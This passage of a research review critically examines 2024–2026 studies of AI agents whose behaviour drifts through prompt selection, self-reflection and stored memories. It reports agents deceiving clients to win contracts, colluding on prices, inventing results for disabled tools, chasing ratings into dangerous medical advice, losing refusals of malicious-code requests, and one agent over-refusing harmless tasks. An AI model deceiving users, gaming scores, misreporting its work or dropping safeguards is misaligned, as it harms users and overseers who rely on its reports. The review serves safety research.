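| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
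| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points although payment did not depend on it. Claude gets more of these problems right when it writes out its working, so a prompt that saves tokens also tends to produce wrong answers. The correlation between token use and accuracy was almost the same within each condition (0.82, 0.81 and 0.78), which suggests that it comes from the model and not from selection. Lande and Arnold's equation describes this correlated response, with a selection gradient on token use and none on accuracy.

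Accuracy in the control rose by 29 points even without selection. This rise was not statistically significant after correction for the study's 12 significance tests (p = 0.117), but a real tendency could easily go undetected in ten runs, and Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule one out. Claude may tend to add material when it rewrites a short prompt, and some of that material may make the agent work more carefully.

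Accuracy in the accuracy market rose 57 points between the first and last rounds. The control ended at 67%, so selection accounts for about 27 of those points (p = 0.041). Answers were also longer in the accuracy market than in the control (443 tokens against 383), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.212). The 27 points may be an underestimate, because the control made two new copies per round and the accuracy market averaged only 0.74, which gave any bias in the rewriting fewer chances to build up there. The token market averaged 1.99 copies per round, almost the same as the control, but its agents ended 57 points less accurate, so selection evidently outweighed any upward bias from the rewriting.

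Selection also narrowed the ancestry of the prompts. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every remaining prompt descended from a single founder. This never happened in the control, although some founding lineages died out there by chance. The payment rules help explain why the accuracy market kept more lineages. An agent in that market breaks even at 80% accuracy, so by the last round the average agent was earning about 70 units and few went bankrupt. In the token market, the average agent was still writing 160 tokens for a payment of 100, and agents kept going bankrupt.

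The evolved prompts are easy to read. In the accuracy market they included "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud". In the token market they included "You are a silent calculator", "Do not write a single word" and "Silence is mandatory". None of these phrases is an instruction to give wrong answers. A reviewer who knew how much the model depends on writing out its working would expect the token-market prompts to cause errors, but another reviewer might take them for harmless requests to be brief.

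Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that this can happen, and it can't be used to estimate how often. They used one model and one kind of problem, and switched off the model's extended thinking. They chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that writing out the working improves accuracy, and they used a pilot to set the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. Wrong answers also earned full payment in the token market. Few customers would pay in full for wrong answers if they could check them, though for many tasks they can't or don't.

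As a follow-up, they suggest a market that prices both traits. In the averages above, careful agents wrote 283 more tokens per answer than terse ones, and their error rate was 84 percentage points lower. As a rough estimate, if each token cost one unit, a fine of more than about 340 units per error would make the careful style cheaper. With a smaller fine, selection would still favour terse agents.

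### When agents know they are competing

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that knew what they were competing for and learned whether they had won. Two agents bid for a client's contract. Each has a private profile that lists its real skills, costs and timescales, and the client sees only what the bidders say. In one example, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder, a junior developer, would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other, a senior developer, needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can truthfully offer what the client wants.

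OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the client and an auditor that compared each statement with the bidder's profile and counted the false claims. There were 50 such scenarios and six bidding models. After a session, the bidder received the result and the client's feedback, analysed why it had won or lost, and rewrote its instructions. Ying and colleagues varied the steering goal for this reflection. One version gave no guidance on honesty, another told the bidder to win without lying, and another encouraged it to deceive. In the first version, which they call "neutral", the bidder still tries to improve its chances of winning, so this version isn't a neutral control.

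The table shows what happened with unguided reflection when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Win rate, before and after | Sessions with any deception | Turns with any deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 0.08, 0.44 | 0.88, 0.94 | 0.52, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.04, 0.20 | 0.84, 0.92 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.02, 0.32 | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.44, 0.56 |
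| GPT-5 | 0.06, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.64, 0.78 |
| Grok-4 | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.86, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04, 0.36 | 0.90, 0.96 | 0.54, 0.70 |

After reflecting on their wins and losses, all six models won more often and deceived in a larger share of their turns. That share also rose for all six when the instructions allowed them to deceive.

Every model was already making false claims in at least 84% of its sessions before any reflection, so reflection didn't create the deception. The number of false claims per session then barely rose, from 3.62 to 3.74 for Qwen. Ying and colleagues describe the "spontaneous emergence" of deception, but their figures fit deception that was already common becoming somewhat more frequent after one round of feedback.

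The win rates are harder to interpret. The "before" figures are identical to the results for single-turn contests, in which each bidder speaks only once. The client must pick one of the two bidders, so win rates should average 50% across the two sides, yet no model won more than 12% of these contests on either side. With only one turn per bidder, the share of turns with deception should also equal the share of sessions with deception, but Qwen's figures are 52% and 88%. Ying and colleagues explain neither mismatch. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from differences in how the "before" and "after" contests were run or counted.

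GPT-4o both played the client and labelled which turns were deceptive, but its labels seem reliable. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time. On whether a given turn was deceptive, their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the experts read the same transcripts, so they could not check the bidders' claims any more than GPT-4o could as the client.

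Ying and colleagues also tested whether a strategy learned in one scenario would work in nine others. This test used only Gemini, Qwen and Kimi, and allowed deception throughout. Agents that hadn't reflected won between 11% and 22% of the new contests. After reflection that encouraged deception, Gemini and Qwen won every new contest. Qwen won 67% after reflection that encouraged honesty. The researchers conclude that deception is a general skill and that honest strategies depend on context.

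The gap for Qwen is three scenarios out of nine, which is weak evidence for a general rule, but the gap has a plausible explanation. A dishonest bidder can claim to meet every requirement in any scenario, and the claim works on any client who can't check it. An honest bidder has to find a real strength that suits the client, and sometimes it has none.

The same three models then classified their own statements as deceptive or honest. After unguided or honesty-guided reflection, they labelled as deceptive every statement that the auditor had. After deception-guided reflection, Gemini labelled 67% of those statements as deceptive and Qwen 70%, and neither mislabelled an honest statement. The models often excused the statements they labelled as deceptive. Kimi, for instance, described misleading information about its alternatives as "bluffing", a normal part of bargaining.

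Ying and colleagues interpret this as rationalisation that can turn into self-deception, but the experiment can't establish that. The deception-guided instructions authorised deceptive tactics, and an agent following them may apply the word "deception" more narrowly without having any false belief about what it said. The evidence is also limited to the agents' written answers, which may not reflect what goes on inside the model.

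### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

The strongest claim in *Evolving Deception* is that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. In evolutionary game theory, this means that once nearly everyone in a population deceives, a rare honest agent can't do better and spread. Write $E(x,y)$ for the average payoff to an agent that uses strategy $x$ against one that uses $y$, with $D$ for deception and $H$ for honesty. $D$ is stable against $H$ if

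$$E(D,D) > E(H,D), \quad \text{or} \quad E(D,D) = E(H,D) \ \text{ and } \ E(D,H) > E(H,H)$$

A test of whether deception is stable would fill the arena with deceptive bidders, add a few honest ones and compare how often each kind wins. A longer test would copy the winners more often and follow the population for many generations. Ying and colleagues ran neither test. Each agent reflected once and rewrote its instructions once. They set this limit to keep long-term drift from confusing the results, but stability is a long-term property. The experiment also had no population in which one strategy could displace another, and no selection between rival versions of an agent's instructions.

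Ying and colleagues' results for honesty-guided agents don't give the missing payoff $E(H,D)$, because those agents weren't honest. They deceived in fewer turns (about 40%), but Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided reflection. Ying and colleagues take the higher number as a sign that honest bidders need more intense rhetoric to win, although by their own definition it counts distinct deceptive claims. Gemini won every contract after honesty-guided reflection, but this isn't strong evidence against the stability of deception because it doesn't show how a truthful bidder would do.

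### When the score asks for the unwanted behaviour

The client's instructions explain much of why deception succeeds in the arena. GPT-4o is told to consider whether each bidder explicitly promised to meet the client's constraints, offered value for money and sounded trustworthy. A developer who needs 21 days for a job due in 14 can meet the first criterion only by lying. The contest then ends, so nobody discovers a missed deadline and no bidder gets a bad reputation. As with Wahi's score B, the scoring error favours something that was already common.

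In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two GPT-5.2 agents acting as sellers a score with a similar problem. Each seller set the price of one product, and buyers could choose either product or neither. Each saw its own costs, sales and profits but only its rival's prices, and the two could not communicate. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

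Let $\pi_i(p_1,p_2)$ be seller $i$'s profit when the two prices are $p_1$ and $p_2$. There are two standard reference points:

$$p_1^N = \arg\max_{p_1}\ \pi_1(p_1,p_2^N), \quad p_2^N = \arg\max_{p_2}\ \pi_2(p_1^N,p_2) \qquad\qquad (p_1^M,p_2^M) = \arg\max_{p_1,p_2}\ (\pi_1+\pi_2)$$

At the competitive prices $p^N$, called a Nash equilibrium, neither seller can increase its profit by changing only its own price. The monopoly prices $p^M$, which a single owner of both products would charge, maximise the sellers' combined profit.

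The sellers shared one prompt, which initially contained no strategic advice. They played four markets of 30 pricing rounds each. A language model, the optimiser, then read the eight records, one for each seller in each market, and revised the prompt after each record. Tian repeated this three times. The optimiser was told to keep its advice general, with no specific prices, and not to use the prompt to pass secret messages.

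Prices were already above the competitive level before optimisation, and the sellers' total profit didn't change significantly afterwards. Pricing became steadier, and by the third round each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under monopoly pricing (p = 0.0303). This can happen without any rise in total profit. Suppose the monopoly profits are 50 each and the sellers earn 60 and 30, which are 10 and 20 away from that level. If they later earn 45 each, both are only 5 away, but the total is still 90. In Tian's data, the sellers appear to have coordinated better and shared the profit more evenly after optimisation, but there is no clear sign that they took more money from buyers.

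The statistical support is modest too. If Tian compared all three later rounds with the starting point, the usual Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and the result would no longer be significant. Tian found similar behaviour in four test markets with different demand settings, but gives no significance test for those.

The evolved prompts never mention collusion. The first revision included advice for sellers to consider their price relative to the competitor's. The next included instructions to "ratchet" upwards when competitor prices rose and to hold a stable discount or premium, and the last added rules about avoiding ties. Each piece of advice could come from an ordinary pricing manual. When both sellers follow the advice, they tend to raise prices in parallel and avoid undercutting each other.

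Two features of the design make collusion likely. The prompt was optimised to raise the sellers' combined profit, which is what monopoly prices maximise. Both sellers also used the same prompt, so any advice to cooperate reached both of them. A test of whether ordinary self-interest produces collusion would optimise a separate prompt for each seller and score it only on that seller's profit. Still, competing shops could face a situation similar to Tian's if they all bought a pricing agent from one supplier that tuned its prompt on its customers' average profit.

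### When more rounds make an agent worse

The bidders in *Evolving Deception* got better at what the score measured, but *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which extra rounds of optimisation made an agent worse at its task. The researchers, at Massachusetts General Hospital, used a system called Pythia to write prompts for detecting symptoms in doctors' notes. They developed the prompts on 200 notes labelled by clinicians and checked them on another 200. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of the notes, chest pain in 12%, and brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID, in 3%.

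Pythia began with only the name of the symptom. In each round, the frozen model, Llama 3.1 70B, classified the development notes. Pythia then measured sensitivity (the share of real cases found) and specificity (the share of other notes correctly left alone). It picked whichever had missed its target, had the model explain the relevant errors, and used the explanations to rewrite the prompt. If the new prompt had a lower F1 score than the one before, Pythia went back to the earlier prompt and used the failed one as a bad example. The F1 score is

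$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of cases found, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of cases missed.

After seven rounds, F1 on the checking notes had fallen for every symptom.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 |

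Results were worst for brain fog. Sensitivity swung between 1.0 and 0.0, and in rounds 3 and 6 the agent found no cases. Its accuracy in those rounds was still between 95% and 97%, because nearly all the notes were negative. A classifier that flagged every note would score an F1 of about 0.06 at this prevalence, and the prompt from round 7 did only slightly better.

Cagan and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system tightened the prompt to avoid false alarms, missed real cases as a result, and then overcorrected. At 3% prevalence, each set of 200 notes would contain only about six cases, so detecting one more or one fewer changes sensitivity by about 17 percentage points. The feedback for each rewrite came from a handful of notes.

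They also say that the damage was greater for rarer symptoms. Their figures support this only for brain fog. Chest pain was about half as common as shortness of breath, yet its F1 fell by 17%, compared with 45% for shortness of breath. With three symptoms and one sequence of prompts for each, it's hard to separate the effect of rarity from other differences between them.

The hospital group tried two remedies. In the first, a guiding agent monitored the scores and redirected the optimiser whenever they stopped improving. For brain fog, this produced an F1 of 0.47 on the development notes and 0.00 on the checking notes. The other two symptoms were less affected, with scores on the checking notes of 0.64 for chest pain and 0.75 for shortness of breath. In the second, a selector agent waited until all seven rounds had finished and then chose the prompt with the best F1 on the development notes.

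The selector prevented the collapse by choosing the round 1 prompt for all three symptoms and discarding everything from later rounds. On the checking notes, the round 1 prompt scored highest for chest pain and close to highest for shortness of breath (0.75, against a best score of 0.76). For brain fog, the round 2 prompt would have scored 0.44 instead of 0.25, but the development notes contained too few cases for the selector to detect this.

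*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a web article from the same Massachusetts General Hospital group, goes further. It says the collapse occurred because the system found it could raise its scores by becoming more conservative, and it calls the instability a property of autonomous optimisation under certain common conditions. But F1 is zero when an agent finds no cases, so Pythia's score would penalise this behaviour on any set of notes that contains a case. High accuracy hid the collapse from observers but did not cause it. The simpler explanation is the back-and-forth correction on very few examples that Cagan and colleagues describe. There is also no sign of a new goal, since an agent that overlooks brain fog in one round and sees it everywhere in another has become worse at its assigned task.

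### The same rule with different models

Selection in a competitive setting doesn't always favour selfish behaviour. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which each starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round, a donor decides how much to give to a partner, who receives double the amount. Everyone ends up richer if everyone gives, but an individual does better in the short run by keeping its units and accepting other agents' gifts. A donor can see how its partner behaved in the previous round, and how that partner's partners behaved before that, so others may stop giving to a stingy agent.

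After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, these knew that only the best-performing half would continue.

The same rule produced different results with different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative in three of their five runs. With GPT-4o, average resources declined over the generations in all five runs, though the absolute change was tiny. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave mixed results, and several of its runs improved before cooperation crashed. These models are now old, so the ranking has little bearing on current models.

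Small differences at the start may have decided the outcome for Claude. In the three runs that became cooperative, agents gave away on average 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources in the first generation. In the two that didn't, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation can't develop if initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to locate that threshold, but two teams that each optimised their prompts once, with the same model and score, could get very different results because their first prompts differed by chance.

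In another version of the game, a donor could spend units to take away twice as many from its partner. This option to punish helped the Claude agents end up with somewhat more resources. Gemini agents punished their partners in 14% of encounters, compared with 0.06% for Claude agents, and ended up with far fewer resources than they did without the option.

Each of these runs used a single model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations in which agents can copy both a more successful agent's model and the attitude in its prompt, which may be collective or selfish. Either trait also has a 0.25% chance of changing at random. Under this moderate selection, populations kept fluctuating around one combination of model and attitude without settling on it.

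Vallinder and Hughes can't say how much of the change in their runs was due to selection. They compared the donations of survivors with those of the agents that dropped out, which gives a rough measure of the selection term in Price's equation. In the best Claude run, selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But copying seems to have changed generosity in the same direction as selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Claude may therefore have become more cooperative partly because it tends to write generous strategies, whichever agents survive. To check this, Vallinder and Hughes propose comparing the strategies of new agents against a fixed background population.

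## What happens when agents store and reuse what worked before?

An agent with a memory can drift just by accumulating records of past tasks, even if nobody varies its prompt or selects the variants that perform best. It looks up the records that seem relevant to a new task and tends to repeat whatever was marked as successful.

### How a good rating becomes a habit

Suppose the shop's agent refunds a customer whose parcel arrived crushed, and the customer gives five stars. The memory system saves a one-line summary, "Refund issued: 5 stars", which leaves out the crushed parcel. A week later, another customer asks how long returns take. Because both chats are about returns, the system finds the note and adds it to the agent's context. The model treats the note as advice and offers a refund. This customer is pleased too, and the memory now holds two notes in favour of refunds.

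Some systems also record each action's success rate, which is the share of attempts that earned a good rating. Suppose explaining the policy has worked 30 times out of 50, or 60%, while the single refund has worked once, or 100%. An agent that always picks the action with the highest rate will then refund every customer. If nine of the next ten refunds also earn good ratings, the rate becomes 10/11, or 91%, and the agent keeps giving refunds. These rates are accurate, but they measure only customer ratings, so the memory doesn't include what the refunds cost.

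### Refusals after ordinary coding work

Shao and colleagues tested whether harmless experience could make an agent less likely to refuse harmful requests. They used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its own attempts, with a frozen Qwen3-Coder-480B model. Over three rounds of practice on 50 ordinary software-repair problems, the share it solved rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, with and without the distilled strategies.

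With the strategies, the agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and its attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The other quarter of its responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks. The benchmark has intermediate scores for code that is irrelevant or only partly works. In another test, Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate fell from 46.3% to 11.9% after it collected memories from a set of programming exercises.

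SE-Agent's two prompts differed in more than the strategies. The prompt without memory was one sentence, "You are a helpful Coding Assistant." The other added repeated suggestions to learn from "previous successful software engineering tasks", followed by the strategies and memories. The drop in refusals could have come from the strategies, from the prompt implying that a malware request is another engineering task, or from the extra length. Shao and colleagues didn't test a prompt of the same length without memories.

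Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran that control on other agents. They let the agents gather experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. With a fixed store of memories, the attack success rate rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points across all seven models and all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful web-browsing requests, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

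For the control, the researchers let memories build up during use, then replaced them with extra description in the system instructions to keep the prompt the same length. These are average attack success rates for the five models they tested this way.

| Benchmark | No memories | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (web) | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| SafeAgentBench (household) | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

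Length alone therefore explains little of the rise in these tests. The control isn't perfect, because more detailed instructions might make an agent more careful, which would hide some of the harm from length. *MemTrapBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion, although it measures answer quality, not refusals. In one of its scenarios, quality was 92% without memory, 94% with harmless memories and 31% with misleading ones. Just a quarter of the misleading history reduced quality to 36%.

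Zhao and colleagues also read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories responsible were ordinary task instructions, such as how to open a container and place something inside, or how to light a flame, with no guidance on when to stop. Retrieving more of them at a time made GPT-4o less safe, even though each was harmless.

Some of the rise has a different cause. In a minority of cases, the memory mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, which let a previously blocked task go through. These made up 39% of Claude's changed cases on the household benchmark. In such cases the agent became more competent, and it may have been no more cautious before.

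Memories of completed tasks might also make an agent less likely to report failure. Shao and colleagues gave two models 30 tasks that needed a tool, but disabled the tool. With a memory of about 1,300 past plans, Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 73.3% of cases, compared with 63.3% without it, and GPT-4.1 did so in 70%, compared with 60%. Each increase is only three cases, so chance could easily explain it.

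### When the memory records ratings

The coding agent's memories contained no information about customers. To study ratings, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which the best-rated action in memory was bad for the user or the business. Each memory held three successes and three failures. In the medical example, the memory also listed a 99% success rate for reassuring the patient and 1% for recommending an emergency room. When a user reported being shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested rest and deep breathing, citing the success rates as justification.

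The researchers ran the cases three times on seven models. These are the numbers of unsafe responses in one run, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Human judges disagreed with it on at most two cases per model.

| Model | Sales (10) | Service (10) | Medicine (10) | Finance (10) | Total (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
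| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Shao and colleagues write that top models, including GPT-5, chose badly in more than 60% of cases. The average across models is consistent with this, but GPT-5 chose badly in only 35% of cases in this run. They suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training, which would explain why Claude refused to help a user steal from his grandmother's retirement account. This explanation fits the results in finance (22 unsafe responses out of 70) better than those in medicine (50).

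With an empty memory, no model gave an unsafe response, even though the rest of the prompt was the same and still defined a successful interaction as one with a satisfaction score of at least 90. The definition did no harm until the memory contained information on how to get such scores, but the researchers never tested the memory without the definition. They describe the result as goal drift, from protecting the user to maximising ratings. However, their prompt had made ratings the measure of success, so an agent that chased ratings could have been pursuing the goal it was given.

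Hand-written memories also can't show how often an agent would produce such memories on its own. Few real logs would give emergency care a 1% success rate. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *MemEvoBench*. They also began with constructed memories, but then ran three rounds of related questions and stored the agent's answer after each. In some runs, they also stored feedback from a simulated user who liked risky shortcuts and disliked cautious advice.

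In these tests, most of the harm came from the memories that the researchers had planted and was present from round 1, though biased ratings can make a bad memory worse within three rounds. On the benchmark's 108 questions, GPT-4o gave misled answers 88.9% of the time in round 1 and 91.7% in round 3 without biased ratings, and reached 94.0% with them. Qwen3-235B's rate was 76.9% in both rounds without the ratings, which raised its round 3 figure to 83.1%. The ratings made more difference in some tasks with tools, where DeepSeek-V3.2 ended at 94.0% with them and 84.3% without.

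### Dropping a costly tool

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, argue that rewards in an agent's memory can override its earlier training, sometimes past a point after which the change sustains itself. Their basic procedure is a short loop:

$$H_0 = \varnothing, \qquad d_r \sim \mathcal M(P(H_{r-1})), \qquad R_r = \mathrm{Env}(d_r), \qquad H_r = H_{r-1} \cup \{(d_r, R_r)\}$$

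$H_r$ is the history after round $r$. The model $\mathcal M$ reads a prompt $P$ that contains the history so far and makes a decision, $d_r$. The environment returns a reward, $R_r$. The decision and reward both go into the history. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

In the single-agent test, the model solved maths problems either by writing Python code, which lost it 0.7 units, or by reasoning without code, which lost it 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The model was given up to five easy problems, on which it rarely needed code, and then a hard one. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, two versions of it that they had trained to use code, and GPT-4.1-mini on 157 hard problems. They trained one version with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, giving one point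 for a correct answer and half a point for using code.

| Easy problems first | Tool use, GRPO | Tool use, DPO | Tool use, untrained Qwen3-4B | Tool use, GPT-4.1-mini | Accuracy, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3% | 59.2% | 45.2% | 58.6% | 59.2% |
| 1 | 41.4% | 58.6% | 52.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 45.2% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 55.4% |
| 3 | 26.8% | 36.9% | 32.5% | 45.9% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 22.3% | 37.6% | 27.4% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
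| 5 | 17.2% | 28.7% | 24.8% | 47.1% | 45.2% |

The GRPO version's tool use fell by 40 points and its accuracy by 14. The other curves are less regular. Untrained Qwen used the tool more after one easy problem, and GPT-4.1-mini partly recovered after its early drop.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the tool was worth. If $p_{\text{tool}}$ and $p_{\text{direct}}$ are the chances of a correct answer with and without code, and $R$ is the reward for one, then using the tool pays when

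$$R\,(p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{direct}}) > 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$$

Han and colleagues give 5.0 as the reward for hard problems, but in their printed example the reward stated above an olympiad problem about a polygon with 2,006 sides is 1.2. At a reward of 5.0, using code is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points, while at 1.2 the increase has to be more than 42 points.

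The difference determines whether the GRPO version was right to give up the tool. At 5.0 per correct answer, its average net reward falls from 2.47 to 1.97 units, so giving up the tool was a mistake by the agent's own score. At 1.2, net reward rises slightly, from 0.22 to 0.26, so an agent that had read the printed prompt would have been right to save money.

Even at the higher reward, the result can be explained without assuming that the agent had a new goal. The prompt told the agent to maximise reward, and every problem in its history was easy. It may have generalised too far from cases in which reasoning alone had worked. Repeating the test with hard problems in the history, and the same rewards and costs, would show whether the agent can learn when to use the tool or just learns to avoid it.

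### Collusion games

In Han and colleagues' multi-agent test, eight copies of Qwen3-8B played a game for three rounds. Each agent chose whether to join a scheme that succeeded only if at least $t$ agents joined. In a typical game, success multiplied an agent's capital by 1.2, failure multiplied a joiner's capital by 0.8, and agents that stayed out of a failed scheme kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the outcome. The researchers call joining "collusion" and trained two versions of the model to avoid it.

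At a threshold of four, 76.8% of the untrained agents joined at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. These figures match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56 decisions, with eight agents in each of seven games. At thresholds of two and four, early successes led more agents to join, including trained ones. In one GRPO game, the number of joiners rose from five to seven to all eight. At thresholds of six and eight, the scheme usually failed, and joining often fell to almost nothing by the last round.

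The size of the reward mattered less. Han and colleagues measured it with

$$k = \frac{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{normal}}}{R_{\text{normal}} - R_{\text{low}}}$$

which is the gain from success divided by the loss from failure. With a threshold of six, joining by untrained agents rose over the rounds only at $k = 4$, the highest value tested.

These results show that agents respond to one another's success and failure, but they are weaker evidence that agents turn against their instructions. In the printed prompt, agents choose whether to "invest" in a shared pool or "keep money", and their stated objective is to end with as much capital as possible. Success multiplies everyone's capital, and no customer or outsider loses anything. Most people would call this cooperation, and joining a scheme that has just worked is a sensible way to follow the prompt. A better test of the claim would be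 a game in which success harmed a third party and the rules forbade that harm.

A third experiment had eight agents negotiate a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit. Some played businesses that wanted it higher, and others played residents who wanted it lower. Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent didn't propose moving the number in its own side's direction. But each agent's feedback was the actual change divided by the change it had proposed, capped at 1 and −1. If a 60-decibel limit rises to 62, a resident who proposed 55 gets $2/(-5) = -0.4$, while one who proposed 64 gets $2/4 = 0.5$. The prompt described a preference for quiet but made reward the overall objective, so outnumbered residents had good reason to change sides. Violations rose in the untrained model and GPT-4.1-mini. They stayed low in a version of Qwen3-4B trained with DPO to keep to its role,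 so experience doesn't always override earlier training.

### Sudden or gradual?

Shao and colleagues saw what looked like a sudden change when they let a customer-service agent build its own memory over 100 rounds. Both the customers and the agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers tested the agent with ten questions after every ten rounds. Its rate of unsafe answers was stable until round 60, when it rose sharply. The logs show that the agent had issued an unwarranted refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. This matches the example of the shop's first refund, and the agent's prompt did include a success rate for each action.

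The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from one simulation with ten test questions, so each answer changes the rate by ten percentage points. The printed prompt for the rating model also doesn't fit the explanation, because it reserves high scores for sales agents who lie about a drone's features. Shao and colleagues may have printed the wrong prompt, but readers can't use this one to check why the refund scored well.

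Zhao and colleagues also found a fast change in online tests, but it came at the start. They measured attack success every 20 steps as agents accumulated memories from harmless tasks. The rate rose sharply and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. Safety declined somewhat further in runs of more than 800 steps. This looks like a general effect of having any such memories, mostly caused by the first few, rather than the result of one unlucky event.

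The tool-use figures show no clear tipping point. Han and colleagues place the steepest drop for the Qwen models between two and three easy problems, but in their table the largest drop comes after the first easy problem for the GRPO version and between the first and second for the other two. The GRPO curve then flattens, as one would expect if each extra example added less than the one before. The collusion games do have a tipping point, because the researchers designed the payoff to jump when the number of joiners reaches $t$.

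Whether a change looks sudden or gradual can also depend on how an agent turns evidence into action. Suppose refunds have a 90% success rate and explanations 60%. An agent that always picks the action with the higher rate gives only refunds, and it switched as soon as refunds overtook explanations. If it instead chooses in proportion to the rates, it gives refunds 60% of the time and reaches that share gradually. Language models can be made to behave in either way. Han and colleagues ran the maths test at temperature zero, where the model always produces its most probable next word, so a small shift in probability can reverse a decision.

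For comparison, Shao and colleagues tested models every ten steps as the models retrained themselves, and describe the loss of safety as cumulative. They smoothed their curves, which would make a sudden drop look more gradual. One smoothed trend and one jump on ten questions don't establish that memory changes behaviour abruptly while retraining changes it slowly. Establishing that would take repeated runs with more frequent tests.

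### Treating memories as references

If agents go wrong by treating old successes as rules, an obvious remedy is to tell them not to. Shao and colleagues added a note saying that the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently. SE-Agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the cases with ratings, unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. The agent still solved 60% of the software problems, with no visible loss of performance there.

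The coding agent's refusal rate fell 45 points with memory, and the note restored only 12.5 of them. In the ratings cases, about half of the choices were still unsafe with the note, compared with none when the memory was empty. The researchers also describe combining the note with task-specific warnings, such as a reminder about safety when writing code. Some of the gain may therefore come from the safety reminders, which might also have helped an agent without memory.

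*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) reports a similar result from a later test. An agent received memories labelled with how much influence each should have, and an instruction to acknowledge them without adopting them. It still failed 42.5% of 200 cases that tested the use of memories across different domains.

Changing the memory itself can work better than adding safety guidelines. For Qwen3-235B, Xie and colleagues found that safety guidelines cut misled answers in the first round from 76.9% to 49.1%, while a tool for correcting memories cut them to 20.4%. In tasks with noisy tool outputs, the guidelines cut the rate only from 77.1% to 74.7%, and the correction tool cut it to 69.5%. Zhao and colleagues tried storing refusals of harmful requests alongside ordinary successes. This limited the rise in attack success, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because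 it had learned to refuse too much.

Removing the memory would prevent these failures, but the agent would also lose its benefits. *What to Admit and How to Present* tested this and found that misleading answers fell to zero, but accuracy on personalised tasks fell to 1%.

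## What happens when an agent's code, tools or workflow are selected?

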